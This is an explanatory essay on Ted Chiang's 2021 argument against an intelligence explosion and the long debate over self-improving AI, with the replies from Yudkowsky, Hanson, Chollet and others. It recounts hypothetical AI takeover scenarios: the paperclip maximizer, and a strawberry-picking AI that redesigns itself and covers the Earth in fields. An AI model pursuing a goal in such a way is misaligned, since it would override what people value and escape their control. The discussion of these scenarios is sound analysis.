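# Ted Chiang's "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" and the debate over self-improving AI

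## The intelligence-explosion idea and Chiang's doubts about it, 1965–2020

In March 2021 the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" in The New Yorker. The essay argues against a common expectation that an AI will one day design a better AI, which will design a better one still, until machines far surpass people. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion. Its supposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. "The singularity" is a popular name for the break in history that would follow. "Takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which might take hours or decades, or might never happen. The debate was already more than half a century old when Chiang's essay appeared, and he had been writing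 fiction about self-improving minds for thirty years.

### Good's argument and what became of it

Alan Turing guessed in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip their makers and should be expected to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject. The idea of an explosion came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good described it in 1959 and gave it its lasting form six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

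1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Each better machine can do the same again, and the result is an intelligence explosion.

The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. He also thought human survival depended on building one early, and he expected it to run on vast artificial neural circuitry.

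An intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow from building an ultraintelligent machine, though Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. If the first machine's successor is ten points better on some scale of ability, the next adds five points, the one after that two and a half, and so on, improvement never stops, but the total gain never reaches twenty points. An explosion requires the gains to stay large from one generation to the next, or to arrive faster and faster. Whether they would depends on how hard intelligence is to improve, which no definition of an ultraintelligent machine can settle. Most of the later dispute is about this gap between steps 3 and 4.

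The idea reached a wider public through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge quoted Good and argued that greater-than-human minds would create still greater ones on ever shorter time scales, until every existing model of the future failed. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come about through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or improved human biology. Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If nobody managed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, hardware progress would level off, leaving very powerful computers that never "woke up".

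Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the intelligence explosion part of an argument about danger. In 1998 he defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Stinson summarizes his argument in *Raising an AI Teenager*, a chapter on Chiang's fiction. Bostrom argues that steady progress will produce human-level AI, which will set off a chain reaction ending in a superintelligence that threatens humanity's existence. His example is a machine that is told to maximize a factory's output of paperclips and ends up turning the planet's resources into paperclips.

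Stinson objects that the chain reaction has to work at every step, and a program that writes better programs need not be any better at running a mine or persuading people. This is a good objection to superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, but it doesn't rule out a narrower explosion, confined to skill at designing AI.

### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the intelligence-explosion idea in blog posts over several weeks. Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They used "foom" to mean a takeoff that is both fast and local. Yudkowsky meant that it would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and that a single AI project would pull far ahead of everyone else on Earth. Hanson mainly disputed the claim that the takeoff would be local.

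Yudkowsky's main reason was feedback. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates it with two ways of holding a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, total returns grow linearly, y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, growth is proportional to the amount already held, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt). On Yudkowsky's account, human progress so far has come from brains that stay about the same while the knowledge they produce accumulates. An AI that rewrites its own thinking algorithms uses its output to improve the thinking itself. Yudkowsky expected this loop either to stall quickly or to accelerate beyond people's ability to follow, because growth at a pace they could follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

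Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that stalled. An optimizing compiler translates source code written by people into instructions a computer can run, and makes the resulting program faster. It can be applied to its own source code, gain perhaps 50 percent in speed, and never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program, modified its own rules of thumb for a while and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought they stalled because both were far too weak to begin with. He expected this to change once an AI understood the theory of AI as well as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

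Yudkowsky cited evolution as evidence that returns need not shrink on the way there. The human brain is only about three times as large as that of a standard primate of human size, and natural selection produced it without any visible slowdown. He also denied that more minds can substitute for deeper thinking. Four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and a thousand scientists who have read a field's papers between them are not equivalent to one who has read them all and can connect their contents directly.

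Readers immediately saw a weakness in the equation dy/dt = my. The rate m can take any value, so the equation fits slow compounding as well as it fits an explosion. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff, but he argued that a human pace is a small part of a wide range of possible speeds, so a self-improving AI would probably move faster or slower than that. His argument would be persuasive if nothing tied the AI to human speeds, but one reader pointed out that people would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and that it would then depend for some time on a human economy to make its parts.

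Hanson, an economist, asked his readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve one another further, keep the results to itself, and then suddenly expand to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. His test case was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers were unusually well suited to this sort of mutual improvement and led a skilled team that pursued it for years. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it broke up having displaced almost nothing.

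Hanson concluded that good tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users. If AI is like other tools in this respect, a lone project that tries to improve itself in isolation misses most of what would improve it. Chiang later took a similar position.

Engelbart's case is an imperfect test, because his team's tools never altered the brains of the people using them. Yudkowsky made this point in the debate, arguing that what mattered was how quickly a competitor's output became its own input, which was slow for Engelbart's team. So the two men disagreed about whether a few deep discoveries can transform intelligence, or whether it is a collection of small capabilities that grows only as fast as many people add to it, and nothing built by 2008 could settle the question.

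Hanson returned to the subject in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016). He wrote that a local explosion looked "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot" and gave fifteen reasons against it. He argued, for example, that in sixty years of AI research the high-level design of systems had mattered only modestly to their performance, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that humans outdid other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may not require much difference in brains. The last of these directly answers Yudkowsky's point about chimpanzees. But Hanson gave each reason little more than a clause, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who had checked the citations and found them much weaker than Hanson's claims.

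Hanson also expected AI to arrive first as scanned and emulated human brains, a forecast that looked less likely as machine learning advanced. The point about many small insights doesn't depend on brain emulation and outlasted that forecast. By 2018 the leading case for gradual takeoff was Paul Christiano's post "Takeoff Speeds," which revived some of Hanson's arguments and added others, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a 2017 survey of authors from two of the main machine-learning conferences, 29 percent said the intelligence-explosion argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent put it at about even, and half called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

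### Chiang's stories about growing minds

Chiang earned a computer science degree from Brown University in 1989 and worked for years as a technical writer in the software industry. He had published fewer than twenty stories by 2019, but his work has won four Hugo and four Nebula awards. The film *Arrival* (2016) is based on one of the stories. Two others relate to self-improvement and suggest different conclusions about it.

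Chiang's story "Understand" (1991) describes recursive self-improvement from the point of view of a man whose intelligence soars after an experimental treatment for brain damage. He learns to perceive and redesign the workings of his own mind. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes about risks from advanced AI, thought the story was not very realistic, but in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018) he called it probably the best account he had read of what attaining superintelligence might be like.

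"The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010) is about "digients", digital creatures that begin as something like infants and live in a virtual world. Their owners have to raise them through years of attention, play and conversation. Ana, who looks after one of them, concludes that the common sense people get from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to produce, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". When the digients' virtual world falls out of fashion, their lives become more limited, which Stinson takes as a reminder that any AI would depend on infrastructure that other people maintain.

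If Ana is right, an AI could not quickly produce a wiser successor by thinking alone, since the successor would need an upbringing too. But software, unlike a child, can be copied, so twenty years spent raising one digient would yield as many grown digients as there are computers to run them. Ana's principle limits how fast the first mind of a new kind can mature. It has much less bearing on how fast such minds could multiply afterwards, or how much research many of them could do together.

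### The 2017 essay on capitalism

Chiang first addressed the fear of superintelligence in nonfiction in December 2017, when BuzzFeed asked a group of writers about the forces that had shaped the year. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) began with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose job is to pick strawberries. It redesigns itself to be more effective and decides to maximize its output by destroying civilization and covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang observed that most people find this absurd. He argued that so many technologists take it seriously because they are familiar with technology companies, which similarly pursue growth single-mindedly and try to wipe out their competitors.

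Chiang thought the picture arbitrary because superintelligence is so ill-defined that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems nobody else can follow. Silicon Valley, he argued, instead imagines "no-holds-barred capitalism". He also found it odd that a machine able to solve problems beyond any human could not step back, as most adults have done, and consider whether its course of action was a good idea. He called this capacity insight, and argued that corporations lack it because the market doesn't reward the people in charge for using it.

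Chiang discussed self-improving machines only in passing. He mentioned AlphaGo Zero, which had just become the world's best Go player within days by playing against itself. It did not make him worry about an AI "waking up", partly because its techniques were no use for physical tasks such as cooking scrambled eggs in a stranger's kitchen. He was far more worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. He closed by asking companies to rethink how they practice capitalism, which would not require them to abandon it.

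The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied on January 15, 2018, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations resemble the feared AI, since both would pursue a goal relentlessly while ignoring most of what people value, but he rejected the conclusion Chiang drew from this. Fusion power plants resemble stars, he argued, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that man-made ones will never exist. He also objected to the charge of projection, the unconscious habit of seeing one's own traits in others, because a determined interpreter can make it against any belief. He thought the charge had the wrong target too, since the worry about AI came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and technology billionaires took it up later. Two days later, Häggström wrote that even though capitalism exists and superintelligent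 AI does not, it does not follow that only capitalism is dangerous.

The critics are right that a present danger is no evidence against a future one. Some of Alexander's own readers defended Chiang by arguing that his real subject was capitalism and that AI was only a way to examine it. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) had presented the essay in much the same way. This defense fits most of the essay but not all of it, because Chiang did write that the doomsayers' fears, though probably genuine, need not "reflect a real threat".

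Chiang's remark about insight assumed that a mind clever enough to see that its goal was foolish would drop the goal. Alexander thought that a mind could understand something without caring about it. His example was Facebook, whose employees know that users value time with friends offline, but which has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This description of Facebook is hard to dispute, and it is enough to show that understanding can exist without caring. Chiang's remark still deserved a fuller answer, because whether this would happen in an AI depends on how people build it, which neither writer discussed.

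Neither Chiang nor Alexander discussed self-improvement. Musk's strawberry picker "redesigns itself" in the first few lines of the story, and Chiang did not question this, though the rest of the story depends on it. One commenter complained that Alexander had not answered Chiang on the substance. Alexander replied, "If Chiang gets around to making an object level argument, I'll answer it." Chiang published such an argument in March 2021.

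## What the March 2021 essay argues

Chiang's essay opens with the argument for an intelligence explosion. It then considers whether intelligence might produce more intelligence in clever people, in faster hardware, or in programs that work on their own code. Chiang argues that none of these gives any reason to expect an explosion, and he closes with an account of how technology has actually improved. According to *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply by another science fiction writer, the believers in an explosion whom he quoted included the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

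### The argument from a definition

Chiang compared the case for the singularity to the ontological argument for the existence of God, as The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* reports. Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk, defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive of. He argued that a God who existed only in people's minds would be less great than one who also existed in reality, so God must exist in reality.

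Critics usually object that Anselm defined God into existence. A definition specifies what would count as God, but people need something beyond the definition to learn whether anything meets it. Gaunilo, another monk of the time, objected that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists.

Chiang thought Good's argument had a similar fault. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine already includes the ability to design better machines, so he could conclude that it would have this ability without examining any machine or finding out how hard machines are to improve. If the definition isn't evidence about the world, anyone who expects an intelligence explosion needs evidence that intelligent beings can repeatedly make more intelligent ones. Chiang spent most of the essay looking for that evidence.

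### Cleverer people and faster computers

Chiang first applied the intelligence explosion argument to people. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blogger's reply, quotes his version. Someone with an I.Q. of 300 could work out how to raise another person's from 300 to 350, and that person could then solve the next problem of the same kind. Chiang asked whether we have any reason to think intelligence works this way, and answered, "I don't believe that we do."

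Chiang used his two I.Q. scores only for convenience, to mean "much cleverer than anyone who has ever lived" and "cleverer still". Most tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 300 would be more than thirteen standard deviations above the average, far beyond anything a test could measure.

Judging by *Story of Your Strife* (2021), a long discussion of the essay on the community site MetaFilter, Chiang also argued that nobody knows how to raise a person's I.Q. from 70 to 100. If a clever enough person could work out how to make someone smarter, clever people should already have managed the easy cases.

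A believer could answer that the ability appears only above some threshold, perhaps at 300, but that is a second assumption. An online summary, also titled *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter*, gives Chiang's response that even then, nothing proves the process would repeat. The step from 350 to 400 might be so much harder than the step from 300 to 350 that the extra fifty points wouldn't make up the difference.

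Some believers in self-improving AI say that an AI could raise its own intelligence without understanding how intelligence works. Chiang took this to imply that brains and AI programs contain hidden "intelligence knobs" that anyone clever enough could find and turn. He saw little sign of such knobs and stressed how complicated the brain's connectome is, the full map of connections between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists mapped their connections decades ago, but a MetaFilter reader remarked that nobody had even started on building a smarter worm.

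Making a computer faster is a familiar way to improve it. Chiang imagined an AI program exactly as capable as an average human programmer, running on a computer that somebody then makes a hundred times faster. In one year, the program would do a hundred years of work. He compared this to locking an average person in a room for a century "with nothing to do except work on an assigned programming task". That person would complete an enormous amount of ordinary programming. But speed changes only how soon the work gets done, and Chiang saw no reason to expect the work to produce a mind better than the programmer's own. The programmer in the example also works alone, which matters for the last part of the essay.

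### What happens when a compiler compiles itself

Chiang's longest example comes from software, where a program can work on itself. A compiler translates source code, written in a language such as C or Rust, into instructions that a processor can run directly. The same source code has many correct translations, and some run faster than others. If a program repeats a calculation a million times and gets the same answer every time, a good compiler detects this and produces instructions that do the calculation once and keep the answer.

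A compiler is itself a program, and programmers often write it in the language it translates. They can then use the compiler to compile its own source code, which is called bootstrapping. The first version has to start some other way. In 1962, Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp. They ran it on an existing interpreter, a program that carries out source code directly, until it could compile its own source code.

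The summary of Chiang's essay calls the example's compilers C1, C2 and C3. Invented figures make the example easier to follow. Suppose C1 is an old compiler that produces slow programs. A programmer thinks of a better way to translate code and writes the source code for a new compiler, whose output will run twice as fast as C1's. The programmer then compiles this source code three times, each time with the latest compiler.

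| Program | Source code it comes from | Compiler that produced it | Time it takes to compile the new source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | New | C1 | 60 seconds |
| C3 | New | C2 | 30 seconds |
| C4 | New | C3 | 30 seconds |

C2 follows the new design but runs slowly because C1 compiled it. When C2 compiles the new source code, it produces C3, which follows the same design and runs twice as fast. When C3 compiles the source code again, the result is an exact copy of C3, so the speedup doesn't grow into an explosion.

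The reason is that C2 and C3 come from the same new source code, so they translate in the same way and differ only in how long they take. C2 produced C3 by compiling that source code, and C3 produced C4 by compiling it again, so C3 and C4 are identical. Every later pass gives the same program, as long as the compiler's output depends only on the source code it receives.

The programmers who maintain GCC, a widely used free compiler, rely on this fact to catch errors. They build the compiler in three stages, which correspond to C2, C3 and C4. GCC's documentation page *Makefile Targets* describes a check that compares the results of the second and third stages. A compiler should give the same output whichever compiler was used to build it, so any difference points to a bug.

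All of the gain in the example came from the programmer who wrote the new source code. That code contains the design, and none of the three passes changed it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), a survey of the idea, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that "gets better at getting better". C3 is faster than C2, but it is no better at inventing ways to translate programs, because neither invents anything. Somebody would have to think of another improvement and write it into the source code to halve the time again.

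Yudkowsky had used the same compiler example in 2008, and his post *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares the one-time gain to buying a single bond. He and Chiang agreed that a compiler improves itself only once, but Yudkowsky attributed this to the compiler's weakness and didn't expect a capable enough AI to stall in the same way. Chiang treated the compiler as the best real example anyone has of a program improving itself.

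The example shows that a program can work on its own code without becoming a better designer. It doesn't settle whether some other kind of program could rewrite the source code and produce the new ideas itself. That program would need a way to tell which changes were improvements, and Chiang thought judging this would be especially hard for a general intelligence.

### Optimizing for every task at once

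Some compilers handle only one language or one kind of program, so their makers can take advantage of what those programs have in common. A general-purpose compiler has to handle any program. Chiang extended this contrast to AI. A generally intelligent program would have to do well in situations that nobody had foreseen. "How much can you optimize for generality?" he asked. He thought some improvement was probably possible, but argued that an intelligence explosion requires practically unlimited improvement.

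Chiang argues that programmers can hardly make an AI perform better if they don't know what kind of input it will receive or what a correct response would look like, because "you have no idea what you're optimizing for" (quoted in *Until Its Time Comes*).

An engineer in the MetaFilter discussion worked through the example of antenna design, which illustrates this more clearly than compilers do. Nobody can just ask a computer for the best antenna, because an antenna has to be best for something. Once an engineer specifies the frequency, the range and how much size and cost matter, a program can score every design and search for the highest score.

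Suppose the engineer wants a better antenna-designing program. This takes a second score that weighs design quality against speed, and a set of test problems. With only one test problem, the search may well find a program that prints a good answer to that problem and can do nothing else. If the tests are the firm's last hundred jobs, the winning program may fail when a client wants an unfamiliar kind of antenna. At each further level, somebody has to choose new tests and a new score. The engineer doubted that "general intelligence" could be defined apart from what people happen to want and be good at.

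Chiang argues that the wider the range of tasks, the harder it is to say what would count as an improvement, and that a system that can't identify an improvement can't work toward one.

### Civilization as the thing that improves itself

Chiang wrote that recursive self-improvement does take place, "at the level of human civilization as a whole". People use simple tools to make more complicated ones, then use those to make tools that are more complicated still. A lathe, for example, can cut the parts for a more precise lathe. The tools can also be ideas. With written numerals, a schoolchild can do multiplications that a clever adult couldn't do mentally, though the child's brain is no better.

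Chiang argues that this process needs many minds. "Innovation doesn't happen in isolation; scientists draw from the work of other scientists," he wrote. Hanson made much the same point about tools in 2008. One MetaFilter reader commented that a computer may be unable to design another computer, but that they couldn't design one either and doubted that any individual could.

This also explains Chiang's remarks about I.Q. Schools make people more capable, which seems to count against his argument. A reader who worked in AI and theoretical neuroscience replied that education is a social system. A brilliant person cannot alone make someone else brilliant, and even ordinary education takes a society, with its teachers, books and accumulated knowledge.

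His example was the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. *Until Its Time Comes* reports that Chiang credited the bomb to the combined populations of the United States and Europe. The project's physicists needed enriched uranium, and the plants that produced it needed builders, machinists and a great deal of electricity. All of these people needed others to feed, clothe and teach them. The physics came from decades of work in European universities.

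A single AI as clever as one physicist could not replace that population, and even one much cleverer than any physicist might not be enough. *Until Its Time Comes* considers the extreme case, in which eight billion AIs, about one for every person alive, run an emulation of human civilization.

The answer depends on what the AIs have to replace. If they must do without people, they also need to supply the farms and power stations, and the number is enormous. If they can buy electricity and equipment from the human economy, as any laboratory does, they only need to replace the researchers, and a much smaller number might be enough. This is the weakest part of Chiang's argument against an explosion, because even if progress needs many minds, it doesn't follow that they must be human. The need for many minds is a strong objection to the idea of one program improving itself in isolation, but a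 weaker one when a large population of AIs can read one another's work.

### How strong the conclusion is

The essay's title states flatly that computers won't make themselves smarter. The subtitle, given in full in *Blinks* (2021), a notice in the science-fiction magazine Locus, is more cautious and predicts that the singularity "will probably never come". Chiang's own wording was milder still. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes him as writing that the more one examines the underlying assumptions, "the less plausible the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes".

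These claims need different amounts of support. Chiang uses the comparison with Anselm, the I.Q. example and the compiler to argue that the usual reasons for expecting an explosion are poor. Even if he is right about that, an explosion could still happen. To conclude "probably never", he needs the claim about civilization. If big advances have always taken huge numbers of people and their tools, then a lone machine that outruns all of them would be a break with everything known about how progress happens. That is a good reason for doubt, but it comes entirely from the human past, so it can't justify much confidence about a kind of worker that didn't yet exist.

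The essay disputes only the singularity, not the possibility of artificial intelligence. Several people on MetaFilter thought Chiang was arguing that AI was impossible, until another reader pointed out the distinction.

### The conversation with Ezra Klein

That same week, Ezra Klein asked Chiang on his New York Times podcast whether people should fear superintelligent AI that replicates itself. Chiang returned to the theme of his 2017 essay, saying that most fears about technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use technology against us".

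Chiang asked listeners to imagine that the whole world was like Denmark, with universal health care, child care for everyone, and perhaps free college and a basic income. The kottke.org post *Ted Chiang* reproduces the passage. In such a world, he thought, people would worry much less about a new technology, because they mostly fear that companies will use it to cut costs by laying them off. He didn't suppose that every technology would be harmless there, but he thought people with a strong safety net could judge a technology on its merits, separately from what corporations might do with it.

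This answer addresses the fear of unemployment better than it addresses the question Klein had asked. A runaway superintelligence, if one were possible, would be as dangerous to Danes as to anyone else. Chiang could set that danger aside only because he had argued elsewhere that it was unlikely.

Klein also asked when a computer program would become responsible for its actions. Chiang said this was a very long way off, though he saw no law of physics against it, since humans are in a sense complicated machines and are responsible for what they do. He guessed building one would cost about as much as the Apollo program. Ten or fifteen years earlier, he said, he would have predicted that nobody would bother, but some people were now rich enough to pay for it on a whim. He didn't believe any of the big AI research programs was on the right track to a conscious machine.

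He also thought nobody should try to build one. Dogs and babies can suffer but are not morally responsible for anything, and he expected machines to reach that stage first, perhaps billions of them. Klein suggested that the machines might instead be happy, and that people might then have a duty to make more of them. Chiang replied that it would be much easier to make them suffer than to give them fulfilled lives. He said people treat animals badly even though they love many of them, and would treat conscious software worse because nobody loves software.

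## Replies to the essay and how far they succeed

Chiang's essay drew many comments but few full-length replies. Scott Alexander never seems to have written the answer he had promised in 2018, and no other prominent writer on AI risk appears to have replied. Two lesser-known writers did. A blogger with some knowledge of AI wrote *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, warning readers to expect mistakes, and the science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries published *Until Its Time Comes* in April 2021.

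The fullest answer from the AI-risk side predates Chiang's essay by more than three years. In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet wrote that "recursive intelligence expansion is already happening — at the level of our civilization", which is very close to Chiang's later conclusion. Yudkowsky replied that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Several of his points also apply to Chiang's examples.

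### Small steps up the I.Q. ladder

The blogger thought Chiang's step from an I.Q. of 300 to 350 sounded hard only because it was big. It is easier to imagine a teacher with an I.Q. of 300 producing a student with an I.Q. of 301, and fifty such steps lead to 350.

This works only if every step is as easy as the first. Suppose the first student gains one point and each gain after that is 2 percent smaller than the one before. After fifty steps the score is about 332, and it never reaches 350 however long the teaching continues. Chiang doubted that the process would repeat, and small steps only make each individual step easier to believe.

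The same test works with Chiang's fifty-point steps, starting from 300:

| Gain at each step | Time each step takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 25, 12.5, … | One year | The score approaches 400 and never reaches it |
| 50, 50, 50, … | One year | The score rises by 50 points a year |
| 50, 100, 200, … | One year | The score passes 50,000 after ten years |
| 50, 50, 50, … | One year, six months, three months, … | The score passes every finite level within two years |

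Only the last two rows are explosions, and they are of different kinds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that if only the gains grow, the score is still finite on any given date. In the mathematical model, the score can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time between generations shrinks toward zero. Real AI systems take time to build and train, so according to the paper, the fastest phase should end once developers can't shorten that time further.

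Shrinking gains don't always imply a ceiling. If the gain at each step is 50 points divided by the step number (50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and so on), the total eventually passes any score, but adding 500 points takes more than 12,000 steps. Predicting how far self-improvement can go therefore requires knowing how quickly the gains shrink.

### Compute as a knob

Chiang doubted that minds contain "intelligence knobs" that somebody could turn without understanding how intelligence works. The best point in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* is that AI has such a knob in compute, the amount of computation used to train or run a system. People can't add a second brain to their own, but developers can get more capable networks by training larger ones with more compute, even though nobody fully understands the networks that result.

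Chiang's example of a program whose computer becomes a hundred times faster also leaves out training. Developers who use a hundred times as much compute for training get a different program, which may solve problems that the original couldn't solve in a century.

Equal gains in performance can require larger and larger increases in compute, though. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modeling of oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in compute brought only linear improvements. If every additional 100 points of chess rating took twice as much compute, an extra 1,000 points would take about a thousand times as much. Somebody would also have to make the chips and supply the electricity. The blogger is right that people can raise a machine's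 intelligence without understanding it, but it doesn't follow that an AI could do this to itself faster and faster.

### Compilers and researchers

In *Recursion Magic* (2008), Yudkowsky had described an exception to the rule that a compiler gains nothing from compiling itself a second time. He imagined a compiler that searches for ways to speed up a program and stops when its time runs out. A faster version of this compiler finds more improvements in the same time, so the version it produces is better again. If the first round makes the compiler 20 percent faster and each later gain is a fifth as large as the one before, the total rises to 24 percent after the second round and 24.8 percent after the third, and never passes 25 percent. If each gain were at least as large as the one before, the total would grow without limit.

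The blogger accepted the compiler as a good analogy but used it to point out that a malicious programmer can rig a compiler to insert a hidden flaw whenever it compiles itself, even though the source code looks clean. That is a good reason to worry about software nobody can fully inspect, but it has no bearing on whether self-improvement stalls.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that a compiler has to preserve what a program does, so it never changes its own design. An AI that could do AI research would change designs, as researchers do, and would write the new source code itself, which in Chiang's example only the programmer could do.

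When readers of the site Tildes discussed Chiang's essay in early 2026, Eric_the_Cerise asked, in *Passing question about LLMs and the Tech Singularity*, whether language models were already improving their own code. Others replied that a language model is mostly a huge array of numbers, and that improving the software around it doesn't make the model more capable. Improving the model requires changing its architecture, training method or data. An AI that tidies its own software is therefore still like the compiler in Chiang's essay, but one that invents a better training method is not.

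Even so, the freedom to change a design doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. EURISKO, an early self-modifying program, started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It could also revise the rules it used for revising rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its creator, Douglas Lenat, had to help it prune its rules, and it still ran out of useful changes, so it would have been a better example for Chiang than the compiler. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. One of his readers answered that any supply of insights would run out too.

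### How general a mind can be

Chiang claimed that an intelligence explosion requires practically unlimited improvement. The blogger replied that generality may well have a limit, but nothing ties that limit to the human level, and it could be a few orders of magnitude higher. This is right, so Chiang's requirement is too strong. An AI that stopped improving at a hundred times human ability would still have enormous consequences. Yudkowsky called this mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite but still lethal. He also suggested testing such arguments by asking whether they would have ruled out humans becoming so much more capable than chimpanzees.

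Chiang also argued that programmers can't improve a system if they don't know what a correct response looks like. De Vries answered that neural networks nearly always have an explicit target. The blogger added that training can produce generality without aiming for it. Language models illustrate both points. In their basic training, they predict the next piece of text, and a computer can score each prediction automatically. To predict varied text well, a model has to learn a good deal about grammar, facts and programming, though nobody listed those tasks in advance.

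Yudkowsky used coin tosses to explain how one method can be more general than another. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. A formula of Laplace's instead estimates the chance from previous tosses. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is one half before any tosses and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It suits a coin with any fixed bias, even if the programmer doesn't know what the bias is. But it can't detect a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon notice. Laplace's formula is therefore more general than the fixed rule, and people are more general than the formula.

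Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has regularities, unlike a random selection from all possible problems, and that some methods are better than others at finding them. This is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence gives designers no definite goal. But it doesn't show what resources it would take to go far beyond human level, and the most general predictor he described, Solomonoff induction, would need a computer that nobody can build.

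### One machine against a civilization

De Vries's main objection in *Until Its Time Comes* is that the isolated AI Chiang argued against doesn't exist. Search engines constantly learn from their users, neural networks train on data from all over the internet, and researchers work together with AI systems. All of this is true, but it supports Chiang more than it damages his case, because it makes AI another tool that civilization uses to improve itself. De Vries largely accepts this. He thinks a visitor from a century ago would see the smartphone as proof of an intelligence explosion, and he doubts that any such explosion will lead to a singularity. He also suspects that human-level AI will need consciousness, but an AI could be very good at research whether or not it was conscious.

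Yudkowsky argued that a single agent can outdo a civilization. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human Go players without studying any of their games. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took Kasparov's win as evidence that human minds combine inefficiently, because they must communicate through the narrow channel of speech.

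These examples refute any general rule that many minds always beat one, but they are weak evidence about research. Go and chess have fixed rules, so a program can play millions of practice games cheaply and get each result immediately. AI researchers have to run slow and expensive experiments, and a method that works in a small test may fail in a large one. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players, so he was not an isolated mind.

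MIRI's reply includes a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but whose computers did not. He guessed that they might progress only fifty times faster because they would spend so much time waiting for results, but that would still be an enormous acceleration. This is a much fairer picture of fast AI than Chiang's programmer locked in a room, since the researchers have colleagues and equipment.

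### When each improvement is harder than the last

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam had made a more mathematical case against an intelligence explosion in two guest posts for the novelist Charles Stross. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, called the posts excellent but compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilizations, since both depend on several probabilities that nobody knows well. Naam's argument concerned one of these unknowns, the difficulty of designing a mind.

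Naam thought that designing intelligence probably resembles computational chemistry, where the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. He calculated that if the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The figure follows if a team with an intelligence of 1 can do one unit of design work in a given time and an AI with an intelligence of 2 can do two. Designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units, so the AI can design one of intelligence √2 (about 1.41), which is 70.7 percent of its own.

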